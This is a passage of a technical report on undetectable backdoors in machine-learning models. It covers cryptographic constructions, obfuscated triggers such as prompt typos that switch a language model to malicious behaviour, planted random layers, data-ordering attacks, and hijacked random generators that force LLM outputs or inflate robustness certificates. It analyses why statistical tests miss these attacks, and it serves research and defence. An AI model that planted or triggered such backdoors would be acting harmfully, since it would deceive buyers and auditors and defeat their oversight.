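Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) found a way around the difficulty in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. The attacker picks a secret seed of, say, 128 bits, expands it with a pseudorandom generator into a 256-bit number t, and puts t in the circuit. The backdoor opens only if the input contains a seed that expands into t. It also requires a valid signature, which makes the backdoor non-replicable.

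Now suppose t were truly random instead of the generator's output. There are only 2¹²⁸ seeds but 2²⁵⁶ possible values of t, so almost certainly no seed would produce it. No input could then trigger the backdoor, and the circuit would agree with the clean one on every input, so obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. The circuit with a random t differs from the one with the working backdoor only in how t is chosen, and no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from a random number. The clean circuit is therefore indistinguishable from the one with the working backdoor.

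To backdoor a neural network this way, the seller trains the network normally, converts it to a circuit, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the result and converts it back to a network. An honest seller would do the same without adding the backdoor. The seed and the signature go into the lowest-order bits of the input.

Text has no such bits, so the version for language models hides the seed in the wording of the prompt, for example in a pattern of deliberate typos. The right pattern switches the system from an honest model to a malicious one. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable way of hiding the seed exists, and leave non-replicability for language models to future work.

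The table compares the main constructions.

| Construction | Honest procedure it imitates | Tester it defeats | Can a customer copy it from examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any training procedure | Efficient, queries only | No |
| Altered random draw (2022) | Training on top of a frozen random layer | Efficient, with all weights | Yes |
| Altered random draw (2026) | Deep network with a frozen random first layer | Any, with all weights (up to a small advantage) | Yes, in the basic version |
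| Obfuscated check (classifiers) | Any training procedure, followed by obfuscation | Efficient, with all weights | No |

Obfuscation appears to combine the best properties, but its guarantee holds only if honest sellers also obfuscate their models. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that sellers have reason to do this because it protects trade secrets and private training data. A bank could still refuse any obfuscated model.

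The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still describes indistinguishability obfuscation as impractical. A buyer could also disrupt the trigger by adding a little noise to the input or correcting typing errors in a prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge this but expect that an attacker could adapt the trigger to survive such measures.

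### Cases that strain the definition

The formal conditions don't require the key to give its holder any special power. Suppose Snoogle trains honestly and plants nothing, but the model has ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find with a published attack. Let Backdoor be Train with an empty key, and let Activate run the published attack. If the attack always works within the distance γ, this counts as an undetectable backdoor under the definition. It also counts as non-replicable, since Snoogle's examples don't let an outsider do anything they couldn't already do.

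Goldwasser and colleagues address this by considering a training algorithm that is guaranteed to produce robust classifiers, meaning ones with no adversarial examples, so the empty key is useless. If such an algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, the attacker can produce a classifier for which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one. Certifying that a finished model is robust would then require information beyond the model itself.

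*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a direct measure of the advantage that the key gives. It deals with a different kind of manipulation, in which two different inputs produce almost the same output. The paper defines a backdoor's strength as the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the difference that the key holder can guarantee. The key gives an advantage when this ratio is above 1, and in the paper's construction the ratio grows exponentially with n/m.

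However, Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to the researchers that the ratio is below 1 for one of the white-box backdoors from 2022, which means outsiders can do better without the key than its holder can with it. That backdoor is hard to detect, but its key may be less useful than the original result suggested.

Ownership marks raise a different problem because they use the same mechanism for an honest purpose. Ngo and colleagues used a signature check to let a company prove that it owns a model. They call this a watermark, but it marks the model rather than the text that a model writes. The owner signs 100 pictures of handwritten digits and assigns each a label that depends on a secret key. An auditor who has the signatures can then confirm that the model gives all 100 assigned labels. Without valid signatures, the CIFAR-10 model gave 14 per cent of the assigned labels and the ImageNet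 model gave none. The models' accuracy on their normal work did not change.

They also gave each of 100 simulated customers a copy with different labels, so the owner could trace a leaked copy. Each copy matched its own labels on every picture and any other customer's labels on at most 23 per cent of them.

Such a mark is still a backdoor in this report's sense. The check accepts any image with a valid signature, so an owner who can sign pictures of digits can also sign other images and change the model's answers to them. If the mark is acceptable, that is because the customer knows about it and trusts the owner.

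The mark also offers limited protection against theft. Ngo and colleagues imagine a thief who steals the model, but their proof that the mark is undetectable assumes that outsiders can only send queries. A thief with the files could look for the check and delete it. The mark doesn't stop someone from training a new model on the old one's answers either, a practice called distillation.

The statistically undetectable backdoor could provide a mark that is harder to find. The owner reveals the key, and anyone can then confirm the mark by running the model on two inputs and checking that the outputs are nearly the same. This works only once, because the key is then public. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this limit.

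What a tester with unlimited computing power could find depends heavily on how the backdoor was constructed. If it uses a signature check, the tester could read the verification key in the model and try every possible signature until one passed and activated the backdoor. Only the size of this search protects the backdoor. An honest classifier contains no such check, so finding a signature that passes would show that somebody had planted one.

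An unlimited search of a model with a statistically undetectable backdoor would also find a working key. But models of the same kind with no planted backdoor have such keys too, although nobody can find them efficiently. Finding the key would therefore not show that anyone had known it before, just as with the number d in Dual EC.

### What the theorems rule out

The theorems show that no efficient procedure can reliably determine from a finished model alone whether Train or Backdoor produced it. In the white-box case, this holds even if the procedure has all the model's weights and training data. Each theorem applies to particular training procedures, and its guarantee depends on a computational assumption, such as that nobody can forge signatures or solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) in a reasonable time.

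White-box undetectability is much less certain for deep networks trained in the ordinary way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that the white-box proofs from 2022 need weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a pretrained model. Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in trained image classifiers, but they only conjecture that these are undetectable. They reason that a tester would have to distinguish between two unknown distributions. Not knowing the distributions also makes undetectability hard to prove.

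The definition also leaves out some evidence that a real bank might have, because its tester never sees an input that someone has altered with the key. A bank that kept every application might notice a run of approvals with strange digits in the same fields, but only after someone had used the backdoor.

The tester also does not see how the model was made. The bank could ask Snoogle to prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, and the theorems do not rule this out. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. The bank could supply the numbers itself, Snoogle could prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest.

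## Backdoors planted through the random draw alone

Goldwasser and colleagues described two ways to plant a backdoor in simple networks through the random numbers alone. A paper from July 2026 extends the idea to networks with many layers. All three constructions use a first layer of random numbers that training never adjusts. The attacker draws this layer from a slightly different distribution that contains a hidden direction, and does everything else honestly.

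### Random Fourier features

A kernel method classifies an input by measuring how similar it is to the training examples, which is slow when there are many of them. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed a faster approximation called random Fourier features. It turns each input x, a list of d numbers, into m new numbers, so that similar inputs get similar results. An ordinary linear classifier then uses the new numbers to classify the input.

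To make feature i, the program draws a list gᵢ of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and a phase bᵢ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the entries of gᵢ and x pairwise, adds up the products to get ⟨gᵢ, x⟩, and takes a cosine. The finished classifier is

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where sgn returns +1 for a positive total and −1 for a negative one. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The gᵢ and bᵢ stay exactly as the generator produced them.

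### A secret direction in the first layer

The planted version relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues introduced in 2021. Somebody picks a secret direction s, a list of numbers with total length 1. A solver who doesn't know s receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of standard normal numbers and

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1).

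Here γ is a fixed scale factor, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means that only the fractional part is kept. The solver has to tell these pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1. A guess at s is quick to check, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. Cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists.

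To build the first layer, Snoogle uses only lists y for which z is very close to ½. Every gᵢ then satisfies γ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ ≈ k + ½ for some whole number k. The backdoor key is the vector γs, and Snoogle activates the backdoor by adding the key to an input:

cos(2π(⟨g, x + γs⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2πγ⟨g, s⟩) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

The extra term is half a turn plus some number of full turns, so the cosine changes sign. If ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, the feature is the cosine of 36 degrees, or 0.81. If the key adds 3.5, the feature becomes the cosine of 3.6 full turns, or −0.81. The same happens to all m features, so the total changes sign and the bank's model approves the applicant it had refused. The decision might fail to flip only when the original total was very close to zero, because the half-integers are approximate and the small errors add up.

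Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Along the secret direction s, the weights lie in thin layers, 1/γ apart. With a secret in 100 dimensions, γ is at least 20, so the layers are at most 0.05 apart, and about 80 or more fit between −2 and 2, where nearly all standard normal values lie. Someone who plotted the weights along s would see the layers, but along almost any other direction they blur into an ordinary bell curve. The spread of the weights along s is also almost exactly what it should be, so common detection methods that look for directions of unusual variation fail.

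The proof of undetectability is by contradiction. If an efficient test could tell Snoogle's model from an honest one, then anyone given a batch of either normal or "pancake" vectors could tell which kind they had by using them as a first layer, training the rest of the model as usual and running the test on the result. The hardness of CLWE rules this out. The argument holds for any method of training the weights wᵢ, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

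Goldwasser and colleagues also made the change to the input sparse, so that it affects only a few of the numbers. If an input has 10,000 entries, the secret can occupy 100 of them. The key then has length 20 and changes each of those entries by about 2. Sparsity weakens the guarantee, because the proof shows only that detection is as hard as the hidden problem, which now has 100 dimensions instead of 10,000.

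### What an outsider can do without the key

Goldwasser and colleagues compared the length of the key with the length of the change an ordinary adversarial example needs, which they expected to be about √d, or 100 in this example. The comparison doesn't hold for the backdoor in random Fourier features. Christ and Gunn pointed out that outsiders can outdo that backdoor without the key.

The likely reason is that changing an input by a distance L in a random direction multiplies its score, on average, by about e^(−2π²L²). For L = ½ that is less than 1 per cent, so the scores after such changes average close to zero, and many of them must have the opposite sign to the original. Anyone who holds the model can therefore try a few random changes of length ½ and keep one that flips the answer, whereas using Snoogle's key requires a change of length 20.

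The key's one remaining advantage is that it works at the first attempt, for a customer who has never seen the model and can submit only one application. But even an honest model of this kind could not have given a bank decisions that remain stable under changes of length 20.

### Two implementations

For almost three years, nobody published a working version. *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (van Harskamp, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, presented the first. The models had to decide whether a point lies inside or outside a circle. Averaged over ten runs, a clean Fourier model was right 99.36 per cent of the time and a backdoored one 99.31 per cent. Adding the key to the inputs cut the backdoored model's accuracy to 6.62 per cent, so nearly every answer flipped. Adding random noise instead cut it to 50.19 per cent, about the same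 as guessing, which fits the calculation above.

Van Harskamp measured accuracy but did not test whether someone could detect the backdoor by inspecting the weights. On a two-dimensional task, they very likely could. The thesis plots the planted distribution over the two coordinates that the secret occupies, and the stripes are clearly visible.

In September 2026, Michael Collins and colleagues published *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, which tests the weights. Using only standard Python numerical libraries, they found that the attack does not require special cryptographic software. With 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a secret spread over 10 of the inputs, the backdoored model reached 68.8 per cent accuracy and a clean one 68.4 per cent.

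The key at first flipped only 86.9 per cent of the answers, which the researchers traced to the thickness of the stripes. Their program allowed each value to miss the half-integer by up to a tenth, and over 1,200 features these errors were large enough to overwhelm many scores. When they reduced the tolerance to a thousandth, the key flipped at least 99.8 per cent. A random fake key flipped about half of the answers in every setting, so an outsider who could query this model would need about two attempts per input to flip the answer.

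Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the models' behaviour, and none found a significant difference. They repeated one test of each kind for ten combinations of sizes, with the same result. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the weight tests check whether the numbers follow a bell curve and whether any direction varies too much, and a layer of pancakes is designed to pass such checks. None of the six tests searches for stripes along an unknown direction. The researchers also compared two clean models with each other to make sure that their behaviour tests were sensitive enough. Those tests found no difference, but since both models came from the same distribution, this shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms.

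They acknowledge the remaining gaps. They didn't reproduce the proof that links CLWE to lattice problems, and they chose their sizes for convenience, using at most 128 inputs with a secret in 40 dimensions. Their results give no evidence that the problem is hard at those sizes. They also left out detectors that adapt their queries to earlier answers, further training of the model, and a defence that adds noise to every input.

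### The version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketched a second construction for a network that replaces the cosine with a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network averages the features max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) and answers according to whether the average exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts only the threshold.

Here the hidden direction comes from the sparse PCA problem. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which data vary most. In the sparse problem, a solver receives a set of vectors in d dimensions and must decide whether they came from the standard normal distribution N(0, I) or from

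N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

where v is a secret vector of length 1 with only k nonzero entries and θ lies between 0 and 1. In the second case the data vary slightly more along v, with variance 1 + θ instead of 1. With unlimited data anyone could see the difference, but with a limited number of vectors chance variation in other directions hides it. If k is well below √d, no efficient method can tell the cases apart, provided that the planted clique problem is hard. That problem concerns a large group of people in which a coin toss has decided whether each pair are friends. Somebody then secretly makes a small subgroup all friends with one another, and the solver has to detect it.

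Snoogle draws its first layer from the second distribution and activates the backdoor by adding a multiple of v to the input. The products ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ then spread more widely, which raises the average and can push it over the threshold.

The extra effect is small, however. In an honest network the average is proportional to the length of the input. If an input of length 10 is at right angles to v, adding 10v raises the average as if the length had gone from 10 to √200, or 14.1. In a planted network with the largest allowed θ, the average rises as if the length had become √300, or 17.3. But an outsider can make a change of the same size by doubling the input, which gives a length of 20. By this arithmetic, using the key raises the average more than lengthening the input does only when the change is more than twice as long as the input itself. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise the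 construction, which they offered to show that the approach isn't limited to cosines.

Van Harskamp built this version too, but could conclude little from it. Even the clean network was right only 54.62 per cent of the time on the circle task. The key lowered the backdoored network's accuracy from 52.83 to 45.30 per cent, and random noise lowered it further, to 43.38 per cent.

### Hidden collisions in deeper networks

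*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa, describes a backdoor whose key allows a large change to an input that barely changes the output, rather than a small change that flips the answer. The resulting pair of inputs could cause a false match in a system that recognises people or objects by comparing outputs.

The result covers networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a frozen matrix A of standard normal numbers with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, so it compresses n input numbers into m. Random compression is standard because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs. The later layers can be trained freely, but they must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from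 0 to 255.

The key is a vector z whose n entries are all +1 or −1. Snoogle picks z first and then draws the rows of A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers in both cases. A change of 1 in every pixel would be invisible, and nobody would object if the network ignored it. For a visible difference, the attacker adds a multiple of z, which increases the error in proportion. The attacker can't choose what the second input looks like, though. It is always the original plus the same speckled pattern, so the key would not make a photograph of one person match a photograph of another.

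The planted matrix looks like an honestly generated one because those contain such vectors too. For a fixed z and an honestly generated A, each of the m entries of Az typically has size √n. The probability that all of them have size at most κ√n, for small κ, is about (0.8κ)^m. There are 2ⁿ possible vectors, so about 2ⁿ(0.8κ)^m of them should meet this bound. That count falls to about one when κ is near 2^(−n/m), which is about a thousandth for 10 rows and 100 columns.

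If Snoogle plants a vector that shrinks no more than that, the planted distribution is the honest one with each matrix's probability multiplied by the number of good vectors it contains, then rescaled. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that this number hardly varies between matrices when n is much larger than m, which gives the bound of about √(m/n) on the distance between honest and planted models.

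Their second bound concerns the strength of the backdoor, the ratio of the outsider's best result to the key holder's. It is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β is the distortion of the later layers, that is, the most they can stretch a difference divided by the least. Depth makes β grow quickly. A common variant of the ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of removing them, and each layer of it can increase the distortion by a factor of 100.

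For large inputs, the numerator is much larger than the denominator. With a million inputs, 1,000 rows and 32 such layers whose weight matrices add no distortion, the formula gives a strength of about 10²³² at a distance of 0.03. In this respect, the construction greatly improves on the one for Fourier features.

### The bounds at the sizes that researchers tested

The networks in the experiments were much smaller. Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothing in ten categories. Its frozen first layer has 256 rows and 784 columns, one column for each pixel. The network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. A separate linear classifier working on the embeddings was right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most about 84 per cent for purely linear models. With the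 backdoor, the embeddings of an ankle boot picture and its altered copy were much closer together than those of two different ankle boots. The researchers had to make the pictures greyer to leave room for the added pattern, which reduced the accuracy to about 86.5 per cent.

For this network, 2^(n/m) is 8.4 and √(nm) is 448, so the formula gives a strength of 0.019 even before dividing by the distortion. A strength below 1 doesn't guarantee any advantage. The bound on the distance is √(256/784), or 0.57, which would allow a test that identifies the backdoored model 79 per cent of the time. Both figures are rough because they ignore constants and logarithmic factors that the theorem doesn't specify, but they indicate that the theorem guarantees practically nothing for a network of this size. The researchers left a precise estimate of the distance to later work.

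They also measured how well outsiders do, using single layers with 100 columns. They planted a key, then ran three programs that search for the vector with entries −1, 0 and 1 that A shrinks most. The table gives the best of the three results and the two bounds.

| First layer (rows × columns) | Size of Az for the planted key | Smallest size found without the key | Strength by the formula | Distance by the formula |
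|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 | 32 | 0.32 |
| 20 × 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 30 × 100 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 256 × 784 (clothing model) | not reported | not tested | below 0.02 | 0.57 |

The planted keys outperformed the outsiders by a factor of 190 million to 390 million, far more than the formula predicts, because the researchers planted vectors much better than any in an honest matrix. By the count above, the chance that an honest matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns has a vector this good is less than one in 10⁵⁰. An examiner with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of signs, find the key and be certain that somebody had planted it. The distances in the last column therefore apply only to much weaker keys.

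Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect the stronger keys, but they leave the question open. They ran a standard test for bell-shaped data on each row of a planted matrix and found nothing suspicious. Like the tests on the Fourier weights, this test doesn't check for a hidden direction.

LLL, a classic program for finding short vectors in lattices, recovers the key if the planted vector is too good. The researchers ran it on layers with up to 50 columns to learn how good a vector they could safely plant. They expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger layers. But cryptanalysts have stronger programs and can run them at higher precision, so the safe limit may be lower than these experiments suggest.

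Ordinary number formats would also weaken the strongest keys. A result of 10⁻¹⁰ requires positive and negative terms to cancel almost perfectly. AI developers often store weights as 16-bit numbers, which are accurate to only three or four digits. Rounding a planted matrix to that precision would destroy most of the cancellation.

### Frozen layers and further training

Few deployed models have a frozen random first layer. Van Harskamp concluded that the white-box backdoors from 2022 are generally unusable in practice because the models they fit perform too poorly to be wanted. The 2026 construction allows much more capable networks but still excludes many ordinary designs. For example, a classifier that reduces 256 numbers to ten scores violates the condition on shrinking differences because it has a later layer that compresses.

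That condition matters more for the proof than for the attack. The key works in any network whose later layers don't magnify small differences too much. But if a later layer compresses, outsiders may find collisions there without the key, so the key holder's advantage is no longer certain. A seller who didn't care about a provable advantage could ignore the condition.

A frozen layer is also easy to check, because anyone can regenerate its entries from a published seed, and a planted layer would not match. After training changes the weights, nobody can compare them directly with the generator's output. An attacker might therefore prefer to plant the backdoor in the starting weights of an ordinary network and hope that it survives training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor would survive, and neither implementation tested this.

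There is reason to doubt that the backdoor survives training in the Fourier case. If the key has length 20, shifting a row of weights by only 0.025 along the secret direction moves the planted half-integer by ½ and cancels the flip. Training isn't aimed at the secret direction, but if it changed every weight independently by about 0.025, the shift along that direction would typically be just as large. The weights have a typical size of 1, so the backdoor would keep working only if training left the first layer almost unchanged.

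Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to protect any network against further training. Their method puts three copies of the network side by side and outputs the majority answer. Changing one weight slightly can affect at most one copy, so the output stays the same. Training adjusts each weight according to how the output responds to tiny changes in it, so when the output doesn't respond, the weights stay the same. But a bank that received three identical copies of a model joined by a majority vote would notice, so the method loses the white-box undetectability that made the random draw attractive.

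### The assumptions behind the proofs

The ReLU version relies on the hardness of the planted clique problem, while the other two constructions rely on the hardness of certain lattice problems. The 2022 paper's assumption is that at least one of two tasks is infeasible for quantum computers: estimating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice to within a polynomial factor, or finding a full set of nearly shortest independent vectors. A 2022 proof by Vafa and others also derives the hardness of CLWE from that of the older, discrete Learning With Errors problem, without any quantum step.

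Both assumptions are about arbitrary lattices. Many cryptographic standards use structured lattices, in which a repeating algebraic pattern keeps the keys short. Anthropic's results of November 2026 concern structured lattices. An attack that exploits the pattern doesn't work on lattices without it, so such a result would not by itself undermine the backdoor proofs. It would not support them either, because the problem could still be easy for arbitrary lattices.

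The lattice assumptions also concern what happens as the dimensions grow, but they don't set a size at which detection becomes infeasible. Existing programs may be able to find a secret in 10 or 40 dimensions even if the general problem is as hard as cryptographers think.

If somebody found a fast algorithm for arbitrary lattices, the proof that nobody can detect the Fourier backdoor would no longer hold. The distance bound of Bogdanov and colleagues would still hold, because it relies on a counting argument and doesn't assume that any problem is hard. In their construction, only the strength of the key would be in doubt, since outsiders might then be able to find colliding inputs in both honest and backdoored networks.

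## Random seeds and the generators that expand them

A buyer who regenerates a frozen layer from its seed can rule out a planted layer, but still has to trust the seed and the generator that expanded it. An attacker may replace the generator with one whose output suits them. A developer may run an unaltered generator from many seeds and keep the one with the best result. An outsider may also guess a seed that came from a small range or a predictable source, even if nobody tampered with it.

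Someone who controls the generator can choose each number when the system needs it, while someone who only picks the seed has to accept every number the generator produces from it. Someone who guesses the seed can't change any numbers but can compute ones that were meant to be secret. What each of them gains also depends on where the system uses the numbers. The table draws mostly on the survey by Prabhu and colleagues.

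| Use of random numbers | What they decide | What control of them can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the data | Which examples the model learns from | Leaving a chosen group out of training |
| Forming batches | The order and grouping of examples | Ruined or slower training, or a backdoor |
| Augmentation | Random crops, flips and colour changes | A backdoor that leaves accuracy intact |
| Initial weights | Where training starts | Slower training and lower accuracy |
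| Dropout | Which parts of the network are off at each step | Worse results for chosen classes |
| Privacy noise | The noise that hides individuals | Recovery of private training data |
| Robustness certificates | The noise used to test an answer's stability | False certificates |
| Output sampling | The next word, or an image's starting noise | Choice of the output |

### Control over the order of training data

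A neural network learns from small groups of examples called batches. For each batch, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on those examples. It uses these values, called the gradient, to adjust the weights. If the batches are random, their gradients average out to the gradient for the whole dataset. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed what an attacker can do by choosing the batches instead.

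The attackers changed none of the training examples and, in the basic version, needed no access to the model. They trained a small substitute model on the same batches, used it to rank the examples by difficulty, and rearranged them. Reordering the batches cut an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5 per cent to between 78 and 80 per cent. When the attackers also regrouped the examples within batches, accuracy never exceeded 31 per cent. In one model, manipulating only the tenth pass through the data still left accuracy about three percentage points lower after the hundredth pass.

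Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors this way. The usual method is to add training pictures that contain a trigger, a pattern that makes the model give the attacker's answer. They instead calculated the gradient those pictures would produce, then looked for ordinary pictures with nearly the same gradient. With full access to the model, their best trigger worked on 91 per cent of test images, compared with over 99 per cent for doctored training data and about 11 per cent for no attack. Without access to the model, the best figure was 68 per cent. A second trigger, made of white lines, worked on only 34 per cent with access and 18 per cent without.

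Each of these batches was the best of 300 random candidates, and the tests used ten such batches. An attacker who has replaced the generator can select each batch separately. An attacker who can only pick a seed would have to try about 300¹⁰, or 6 × 10²⁴, seeds to find one that produces ten batches that good. Planting this particular backdoor is therefore infeasible by picking a seed, though fairly easy by replacing the generator.

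### False certificates of robustness

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change to an input below a stated size will alter the model's answer. An attack that drops a model's accuracy to 31 per cent attracts attention, but an attack on the certificate may not, because the certificate is what a careful user would check.

Randomised smoothing is a widely used way to produce such certificates. It adds random noise to many copies of an input x, runs the classifier f on each copy, and returns the most common answer. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

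g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + e) = c), where e ~ N(0, σ²I).

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this answer stays the same for every change to x smaller than the certified radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on the standard bell curve. In practice the program estimates a cautious lower limit for p_A and replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, so the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, a p_A of 60 per cent gives a radius of 0.06, and a p_A of 99 per cent gives 0.58.

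The proof assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, violated that assumption in two ways. They first drew the noise from a different distribution. Uniform noise inflated many radii, but it also cut the number of correct answers on 500 images from 374 to 140, which a user would notice.

Their second attack altered the underlying random number generator. Software typically builds a normally distributed number from 64 random bits, one of which sets the sign. They tampered with one bit in every 64, which made the noise lean to one side. Accuracy stayed close enough to its usual level that a user would probably not suspect anything. The most extreme version inflated one image's radius by a factor of 81.

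That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the image's honest certificate was already nearly worthless. With the 10,000 noisy copies per image that Dahiya and colleagues used, the method can't certify a radius above about 0.8, so the honest radius was at most 0.01 and the cautious estimate of p_A was below 52 per cent. The more ordinary cases matter more. Among images that kept their classification, 28 per cent received a radius at least 1.5 times too large, while 24 per cent received one that was too small. Cohen and colleagues had found adversarial examples for 17 per cent of inputs when they searched within 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53 per cent within twice the radius. A user who trusted the inflated certificates would be exposed to many such adversarial examples.

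### What statistical tests can show about a generator

NIST publishes a suite of 15 tests for random number generators. The simplest counts ones and zeros. Dahiya and colleagues found that the milder versions of their attack passed three of the tests, including this one, at the minimum recommended input of 100 bits. Pass rates fell clearly only with inputs above 100,000 bits.

A test that counts ones can miss a biased generator if the sample is too short. Suppose a generator makes 60 per cent of its noise positive by setting the sign bit to one only 40 per cent of the time, and leaves the other 63 bits of each number alone. In 100 bits there will be on average 0.16 fewer ones than expected, but chance alone moves the count by about 5. In a million bits there will be about 1,560 fewer, and chance moves the count by only about 500. The generator would then fail the test about 70 per cent of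 the time. The researchers measured a very similar rate for one of their milder attacks, which passed 299 of 1,000 runs of a million bits. A good generator should pass at least 980.

Testing longer inputs would catch this generator, and the researchers recommend doing so. They also recommend testing the normally distributed noise, since an attacker can tamper with the step that converts bits into noise. However, one normality test on 5,000 samples caught the lopsided noise but missed noise bunched too close to zero, and an untampered generator failed a different normality test. The full NIST suite takes hours to run, so nobody can apply it to every random number used in a training run.

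More data and better tests would still not certify a generator. Each test detects a particular kind of pattern, so passing it rules out only that pattern. An attacker can avoid all such patterns by running a well-designed cryptographic generator from a seed that only the attacker knows. The output would look random, but the attacker could predict every number, as the holder of the secret behind Dual EC could.

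Tampered code could return proper random numbers when tested and different ones when the model runs. Tests also can't reveal a seed that an attacker selected, because the generator that expands it works correctly.

### Control over what a model writes or draws

Someone who tampers with the generator can also steer a model after training. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software uses a random number to pick one. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that replaces the random number to force whole sequences of tokens. The attack succeeded in 538 of 540 trials on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The two failures involved tokens with a probability below one in ten million. On four newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, all 720 trials succeeded,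 and safety training made no difference.

The success rate is unsurprising, since an attacker who controls the draw also determines the choice. The attack also requires code running inside the system with access to the model's probabilities at each step, and anyone with that access could rewrite the finished text directly. Its advantage is that the weight file still matches its published hash and the probabilities remain correct.

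You et al. say that checks on how probable the text is would miss the attack too. This is doubtful if the attacker forces unlikely words. Ten tokens in a row with a probability of one in a thousand each would occur by chance once in 10³⁰ attempts, and anyone with a copy of the model can calculate that. The attack would be much harder to notice if it only affected the choice between likely words. If a loan assistant gave "approve" and "refuse" similar probabilities, an attacker could choose between them for every applicant without producing an odd sentence.

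A parallel study, *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covered diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers controlled the noise in three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and got the same picture, pixel for pixel, in all 100 trials for each setting, without changing the weights. This required the user to type a prompt that the attacker had anticipated. With other prompts, the result was only somewhat closer to the attacker's picture, scoring 0.22 to 0.28 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for pictures made from untampered noise. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* applies the same kind of tampering to text watermarks.

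### The proposed quantum generator

Both studies propose the same defence, a card that derives random numbers from quantum fluctuations of light. The card uses no seed from which anyone could predict the numbers. In 100 trials on the language model, the attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero, and the typical delay per token rose by only 0.6 per cent.

In the experiments, however, the software read the numbers from a file of 50 million that the card had generated beforehand. An intruder can copy or overwrite numbers stored on a disk, like any other data. The supply is also limited for pictures. A picture 512 pixels square needs 16,384 numbers, so somebody has to refill the file after about 3,000 pictures.

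As You et al. argue, a cryptographically secure software generator would not help against an attacker who has replaced the module, because that attacker can return any value they like. But the same attacker could also replace the function that reads the quantum file. In the image experiments, the defence worked because the program passed its noise directly to the model and never called the compromised function. Numbers from the operating system's pool of physical noise, passed in the same way, would have avoided that function just as well. You et al. mention such sources as a cheaper alternative.

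The bigger difficulty is that a customer can't tell whether the card was used. You et al. suggest monitoring its output with the NIST tests, but a software generator with a secret seed passes those too. Physical randomness also removes a check that a seed makes possible. If a provider commits to a seed in advance, an auditor who later receives it can rerun the model on matching hardware and confirm each word. A quantum measurement can't be rerun, so the auditor would have to rely on the provider's log of the numbers, which the provider could have made up or chosen from several logs. Public beacons and joint coin flipping can supply the missing evidence.

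The quantum card is therefore useful to an operator who trusts the machine it sits in and wants numbers that outsiders can't predict, but it doesn't help someone who distrusts the operator.

### How much a developer gains by picking a seed

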